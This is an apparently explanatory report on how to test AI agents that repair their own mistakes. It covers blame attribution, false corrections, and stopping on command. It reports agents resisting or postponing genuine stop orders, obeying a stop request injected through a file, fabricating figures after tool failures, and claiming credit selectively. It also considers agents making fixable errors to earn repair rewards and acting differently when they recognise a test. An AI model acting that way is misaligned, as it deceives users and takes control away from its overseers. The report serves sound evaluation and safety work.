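They also asked models to explain 200 ambiguous failures, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside reviewer. In 22 of the 100 failures involving a human user, GPT-5 blamed something external when it was the actor but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer. It did the reverse in one. GPT-5.1 was more consistent, but it blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100. These failures had no correct explanation, so the results can't show which judgement was wrong, but they do show that a tester should put the same case to the agent in both roles.

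Where a fault enters can distort a comparison between how agents handle their own faults and how they handle others'. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain of companies seemed to excuse their own side. In one setting, they correctly traced 13.4% of the defects from their own company and 44.3% of those from others. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for where in the chain each defect entered. With only one company in the chain, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on the entry point. A test should therefore introduce the agent's own faults and others' faults at the same points.

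A user's bad advice is another useful case. *XYEval* (2026) reports that agents' "I think"-style claims more than doubled when a request contained a misleading suggestion, apparently because the agents adopted the suggestion as their own idea. An agent that does this may later apologise for the user's mistake, or fail to warn the user that the suggestion was wrong.

To test how an agent responds to bad luck, the tester can control the outcome of a sound decision. Suppose an agent knows from thousands of deliveries which of two couriers is more reliable, and picks that one. In one version of the test the parcel arrives intact, and in the other it breaks. The agent should help the customer whose parcel broke, but its next ten choices of courier should be the same in both versions. The agent must know the odds beforehand, because otherwise it would be reasonable to learn from a broken parcel.

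### What to measure

Five measurements cover most of what can go right or wrong:

- **Correction rate.** One figure with blame and one without.
- **False-correction rate.** Again, one figure with blame and one without.
- **New damage.** Any harm in the final state that the repair caused and the original error did not.
- **Honesty.** Whether the agent's account matches the log, including what it could not repair.
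- **Stopping.** The number of actions the agent takes after the repair is complete.

The tester needs a record of each task before and after the repair, because a total score doesn't show how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with an older experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. The model might have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine of its mistakes. The false-correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 9%, and the correction rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

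Scoring software can also record corrections that never happened. If it can't read the format of the first answer but can read the second, it counts a correction even when the answer hasn't changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that such format changes explained almost all of the variation in the apparent benefit of self-correction in its experiments.

Repeated repairs often cause new damage. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), when a language model simply tried again, 22.7% of its corrections made its output worse. Restoring earlier versions, breaking cycles of repeated changes and stopping when progress stalled reduced this to 8.2%. A repair can also fix the mistake but change more than it needs to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that agents wrote 83% of their unneeded code while making the fix and 4% while debugging. A tester should therefore compare a repair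 with the smallest one that would have worked, as well as check for code left over from debugging.

To test honesty, the tester should compare the agent's statements with the facts, because its tone is a poor guide. An apology is easier to recognise than a correction. When Alnasser and colleagues had two people label the same chatbot replies, the labellers agreed in 97% of cases on whether a reply contained an apology, but in only 69% on what had happened to the original claim.

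Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents whose tools sometimes failed. One agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%, with rates for individual agents from 5.5% to 25.9%. Two language models graded the same runs and agreed in 94% of cases when checking against the true answers, but in only 67% when classifying the agents' behaviour.

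### Mistakes made in order to be fixed

A reward for repairs may teach an agent to make mistakes that it can fix. To check for this, the tester should measure how often the agent's first attempts are wrong before and after training the drive, using tasks the agent did not see in training.

An unchanged error rate doesn't rule out deliberate mistakes, because they may have replaced honest ones that the agent learned to avoid through practice. To check, the tester can train a second copy on the same tasks without any reward for repair. If the copy with the corrective drive makes more mistakes on its first attempts, and the extra ones are unusually easy to fix, the reward is probably causing them. The tester can also tell the agent that nobody will review or reward a repair. Its first attempts should not suddenly improve.

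Small tests can easily miss the effect. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the tester would need about 2,200 tasks for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Two extra errors per hundred tasks could matter a great deal when an agent handles thousands of payments.

### When false repairs do more harm

The break-even rule for reviews gives repairs and false repairs equal weight. To allow for unequal costs, let B be the benefit of a repair and H the harm of a false one. With a, c and k still standing for accuracy, correction rate and false-correction rate, the review pays when

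(1 − a)·c·B > a·k·H.

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, corrects half of its errors, spoils 5% of its sound results, and B equals H. In 1,000 tasks it makes 50 errors and corrects 25 of them, but it spoils 47.5 of the 950 sound results. Its accuracy falls by 2.25 percentage points. For a net gain, k, the share of sound results it spoils, has to fall below 0.025/0.95, or about 2.6%.

The table gives the highest false-correction rate at which a review breaks even, for an agent that corrects half of its errors.

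| Accuracy before review | Harm equals benefit | Harm is five times the benefit | Benefit is five times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

More accurate agents therefore need fewer false alarms, and they may also be worse at finding the errors they still make. In a comparison of older models, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, against 22% of DeepSeek's. After repeated reviews, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek 20%. If c falls from 50% to 20% in the example above, the limit on k drops from 2.6% to about 1.1%.

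A test also has to be large enough to show that k is below the limit. If an agent reviews 113 sound results without spoiling any, the tester can be 95% confident that k is below 2.6%. If the limit is 0.5%, the agent has to review about 600 without spoiling any.

False alarms are a problem for outside checkers too. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitoring agent rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 right ones. They replaced most of its judgement with ordinary code that checks whether the figures in an answer appear in the tools' output or follow from it. They also let the answering agent revise and resubmit rejected answers, which lowers H. With the full monitor, correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

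The rule leaves out the resources that the review uses, which the designer should subtract from the benefit. Averages can also hide rare disasters. If one false repair in a thousand deletes a database, the designer should apply the rule separately to repairs that the agent can undo and those it can't.

### Repair against an order to stop

A corrective drive gives an agent a reason to finish its repairs, which can conflict with a human's order to stop. If the agent obeys at once, it may leave a database half restored. But if it is allowed to continue whenever it judges a repair important, its principals have lost control over it, and they may have ordered the stop because the repair was going wrong.

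*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a sensible rule. Unfinished work is no reason for an agent to continue, but the agent may take the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, and should then report what it has done. For example, an agent that has overcharged 40 customers and is refunding them one at a time should not keep going just because some customers are still owed refunds.

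| When the order arrives | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Before the first refund | Refund nobody, and report the overcharges |
| Between two refunds | Stop, and list the customers still owed money |
| After money has left one account but before it reaches another | Complete or reverse that transfer, whichever the rules specify, then stop |
| After the last refund | Stop, and report that the repair is complete |

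The designer should define the minimal step in advance. Otherwise an agent might decide that no state is safe until all 40 customers have their money. Better still, the payment software could complete or reverse a half-finished transfer by itself, so that the agent has no reason to continue.

Agents in ordinary tasks usually stop when asked, though some prioritize the task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded runs and tested seven models a total of 63,000 times. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

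Some of the reasons agents gave for refusing resemble a drive to finish repairs. On the programming tasks, the agent mentioned in 14.4% of refusals that the work was nearly done. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues did not single out agents that were repairing their own mistakes. A tester could send an agent the same orders during ordinary work and during repairs of similar length. If the agent disobeys more often during repairs, the drive is interfering with human control.

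The test should also include fake stop requests, because an attacker who can use one to stop a repair can keep the damage in place. In one test, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 runs and Claude Fable 5 in one. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 ignored 23.0% of genuine stop requests when it couldn't check who had sent them, and none when it could.

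Software outside the agent can enforce a stop. In Munirathinam's experiments with older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on after all 40 requests to halt. A program that ended the agent's run on the same signal worked in all 120 trials. Such a program can still interrupt a repair at a bad moment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that killing a running tool loses its partial work. It recommends sending the stop at every phase of a run, including while a tool is working or the agent is waiting to retry, and checking that no new action begins afterwards.

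### The limits of staged faults

Some faults, such as an agent deleting a database, are too rare or unsafe to wait for in real use, so testers introduce them deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes this method, called fault injection, which engineers have long used on ordinary software. With agents, the result depends heavily on which fault the tester chooses. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed, but only about half of those in which it returned bad data. A tester who used only obvious failures would overestimate how well agents notice trouble.

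An error from a faulty tool is also someone else's, at least until the agent presents the bad data as fact. Testing whether an agent repairs genuine errors requires mistakes that the agent itself has made. The experiments with planted errors in training showed that a model can handle artificial mistakes well and still overlook its own. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the opening of a model's solution and let the model continue. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89.3% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 96.4% without the alteration. The researchers warn that such errors may be artificially easy to fix.

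How well a model recovers from an error also depends on who wrote the text around it. QwQ 32B Preview solved 66.4% of the problems when it continued from its own altered opening, but 24.0% when another model had written the opening. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) reports that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a user's message. A tester who presents mistakes in a user's message will therefore overestimate how well an agent checks itself. It is better to run the agent many times and continue from the runs in which it errs naturally.

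An agent may also have had no chance to notice the fault before acting on it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline tool that reports a successful booking change when nothing has changed. If the agent tells the customer that the booking has changed and only then reads the booking, it has not ignored any evidence. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false fact and contrary evidence eventually appeared. The evidence came before the agent first used the fact in only 17 of those runs. The other 27 can show whether an agent corrects itself afterwards, but not whether it disregards warnings.

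### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might repair its mistakes and report them candidly only when it thinks someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

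Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, in different directions for different models. In another experiment it cites, adding or removing written remarks about a test had little effect on answers. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning won't settle whether it did. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

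Models can sometimes also tell that a tester has written part of their record. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, and it never wrongly disowned its own text. In longer programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. An agent that disowns a staged mistake may therefore be avoiding blame, or it may correctly recognize that it didn't make the mistake.

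Testers can make staged cases harder to recognise by building them from real work. Outside judges found Biyani and colleagues' tests less recognisable when they came from developers' sessions than when they came from benchmarks. Developers can also audit a random sample of an agent's ordinary work for errors that it neither repaired nor reported. If the agent leaves many more errors unreported in its ordinary work than in tests of similar difficulty, developers should trust the audit more than the tests.
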